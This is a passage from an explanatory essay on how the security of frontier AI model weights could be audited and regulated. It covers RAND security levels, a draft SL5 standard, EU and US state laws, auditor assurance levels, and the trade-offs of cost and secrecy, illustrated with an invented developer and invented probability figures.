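METR did review one section of the previous report, using non-public material from Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This suggests that such a review could give a franker verdict than customers usually get from an auditor. The section was about models that automate research, so METR's verdict has no bearing on whether the weights are safe.

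Without such access, outsiders have to guess. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that staff at the cloud companies that host Claude could get at its weights if their executives agreed, which would contradict Anthropic's policy as written. It also claims, as a "best guess", that many attackers weaker than states could now do the same. The post raises a fair question about carved-out suppliers, but it isn't evidence that anybody has access to the weights. To answer the question, an auditor would have to find out who at each host can open the machines, and Anthropic would have to say whether such a person counts as a "sophisticated insider".

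### Standards inside RAND's levels

RAND's benchmarks include familiar standards, but each standard is one item on a longer list.

| Level | Standard in the benchmark | What else the level calls for |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST 800-171, the US government's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information | Monitoring of the whole supply chain |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Testers who try to steal the weights; few entry points; critical limits built into hardware |
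| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret material | An isolated network for the weights |

The SL4 benchmark therefore requires FedRAMP High, but a company that meets FedRAMP High may still be far from SL4. For example, xAI is seeking FedRAMP High authorisation for Grok, with the US Department of Agriculture as its sponsor, FedScoop reported in April 2026. It will have to satisfy more than 400 controls. If it succeeds, it will have completed one demanding item on RAND's list, and only for the systems inside the authorisation boundary, which could exclude the cluster where xAI trains its next model.

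Developers still have good reason to start with the standards. The Defense Department's Inspector General found contractors that didn't use multifactor authentication consistently, although NIST 800-171 requires it. A developer with the same fault would waste money on custom hardware to limit outgoing data, since a thief could start with a guessed password. RAND includes the standards because stronger measures depend on them, but it warns that even a complete benchmark is not a compliance regime.

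### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues have started to turn SL5 into requirements that a developer could follow and an assessor could check. Their March 2026 draft is an overlay on NIST 800-53, the catalogue of controls that FedRAMP's Rev5 uses. An overlay contains only what an organisation must add or change, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what else SL5 would require. Later versions will map the requirements of FedRAMP High and of the Defense Department's rules for secret data to SL5's.

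The first version focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The weights would sit in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how fast data could leave an enclave would hold even if every other defence failed. Anything too large to send within that limit would travel on encrypted disks.

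An assessor could test some of these requirements directly, for instance by measuring the speed of the outgoing connection and calculating how long a theft would take. Other requirements go beyond what developers can buy. The draft notes that commercial AI chips still have gaps, partly because their makers don't try to protect them against physical attack.

The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. In government, an outside official accredits such a room before anyone uses it. In the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the room, and the developer's own vetting would replace government security clearances. One company would therefore build the site, choose the staff and approve the result, whereas even SOC 2 requires an outside auditor.

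One practical reason for developers to accredit themselves is that a private company can't simply call in the government's accreditors. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether developers will need the government's help. As long as a developer accredits itself, though, a customer should treat "SL5 accredited" as the developer's own claim.

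### What the law asks developers to show

The European Union comes closest to requiring what the SOC 2 criteria leave out. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reproduces the Code's two main security measures. Under Measure 6.1, a developer that signs the Code must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it aims to stop. Under Measure 6.2, it must put safeguards in place to meet that goal, covering unreleased weights, insider threats and "security assurance", among other things.

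Critics can test a developer's security claim more easily if it names the attacker it is meant to stop. If Larkfield had to name one, it could no longer describe its security only as "appropriate to the level of risk". But developers still set their own goals, and two companies with equally valuable weights could name quite different attackers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the Act. A regulator can judge from a written goal and a list of measures whether the measures suit the goal, but it would need a test to find out whether they would stop the attacker.

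California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased model weights. Anthropic has published one that covers the protection of its weights. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. As in a SOC 2 audit, the company is held to its own description of its controls. A developer could therefore comply by promising little and doing it, and one that took every measure it promised would comply even if a nation-state copied its weights.

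New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. As with FedRAMP's incident reports, developers can report only the incidents they notice.

In June 2026, Anthropic discussed a proposal for a federal law that would go beyond published frameworks by adding catastrophic-risk testing of models and licences for the evaluators. Testing what a model can do doesn't show whether someone can steal it. An evaluator who spends months inside a company might find that a biology safeguard is weak but never learn that an attacker could reach the model's weights through a payroll server. Such a law would fill the gap in today's certificates only if it also required testers to attack the company's network.

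### Rules about measures and rules about outcomes

Security rules can be prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive rule specifies a measure, such as a hardware key for everyone who uses the weights cluster. An auditor can check it quickly, and a small firm knows what to buy. But an intruder with a stolen session can get in even if the firm follows the rule. An outcome-based rule specifies a result, such as preventing ten professionals with $1 million from copying the weights. The firm can choose its own methods and replace them when attackers learn new ones. Compliance is hard to prove, however, because testers have to simulate that attack.

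The four approaches that Mitch and colleagues sketched for AI differ on this point. The security and burden ratings are their own judgements.

| Approach | Who takes part | Type of rule | Expected security | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | Prescriptive and outcome-based | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Prescriptive, scaled to risk | Medium | Medium |
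| Industry certification | Volunteers | Probably prescriptive, with some flexibility | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | None in common | Low | Light |

Only the first approach includes outcome-based rules, and only it uses government penetration tests to check compliance. Outcome-based rules need such tests, because without them regulators would have to take a developer's word that it complies. This approach would also include inspections, quarterly risk reports, protection for whistleblowers and the power to suspend a developer's operations. The voluntary approaches can't be as strict, because developers could stay out. Mitch and colleagues think an industry scheme might win more sincere cooperation, since people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

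### How far to trust the auditor's findings

Even a well-designed rule needs an auditor whom the developer can't mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much confidence an audit deserves. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all leading developers. This level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

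Several parts of the proposal address problems with SOC 2. Auditors would look at the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use, so management couldn't leave the research network out. A finding would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that without high standards the system could become a "checkbox exercise", and they call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

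The assurance levels measure something different from RAND's security levels. An AAL is about whether the auditor's findings are true, and an SL is about which attackers the system should stop. An auditor could in principle reach AAL-4 and conclude, with great confidence, that Larkfield's security is poor. The two combine like this:

P(A fails) = P(account true) × P(A fails | account true) + P(account false) × P(A fails | account false)

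Suppose a better audit raises a customer's confidence in Larkfield's account of its controls from 80 to 99 per cent. These figures, like the others, are invented.

| Attacker | Chance he fails if the account is true | Chance he fails if it is false | Estimate at 80% confidence | Estimate at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 95% | 40% | 84% | 94% |
| OC5 operation | 20% | 5% | 17% | 20% |

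The better audit is clearly worthwhile against the criminals, because the controls work well against them if they exist. It hardly changes the estimate for the OC5 operation, which would probably succeed even if Larkfield had described its controls perfectly. Larkfield would need stronger controls to change that estimate.

### Objections on cost, secrecy and burden

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation, keep small firms out of the market and weaken American companies against foreign rivals. Their main remedy is proportionality, so that the strictest rules apply only to developers of high-risk models. This would spare a start-up with a small model the cost of complying, but the few leading companies would bear all of it while racing one another. Anthropic gives this problem as its reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally. A law that binds all of the leading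 companies would ease the problem within one country, but not between countries.

Besides costing more money, SL5, the highest security level, could limit how developers train models. Many would like to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might be impossible if large transfers between enclaves have to go by disk. In May 2026, Anthropic said that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI may arrive, but that it was still studying the question. If Anthropic is right, a law that required SL5 in 2027 would force developers to either stop work or break the law.

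Secrecy is harder to deal with, because deeper audits create new targets. An auditor who knows where Larkfield keeps its weights, who can approve access and which alarms don't work is worth bribing or hacking. If a spy has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights on his own but a 30 per cent chance with the auditor's notes, an auditor who carelessly lets those notes leak has made Larkfield less safe. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, and that AI systems summarise material no outsider may see. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, so the developer would have to show that it couldn't tamper with the system that wrote it.

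Good auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, but the Delve affair shows how easily standards can slip as a compliance business grows. People who can imitate an intelligence service are even scarcer, and many of them work for intelligence services. Mitch and colleagues suggest that even without new rules, the government could give developers more access to its penetration testers and its programmes for vetting staff. That would cost developers little, and a developer that failed a penetration test would learn about the weakness before a foreign service used it.
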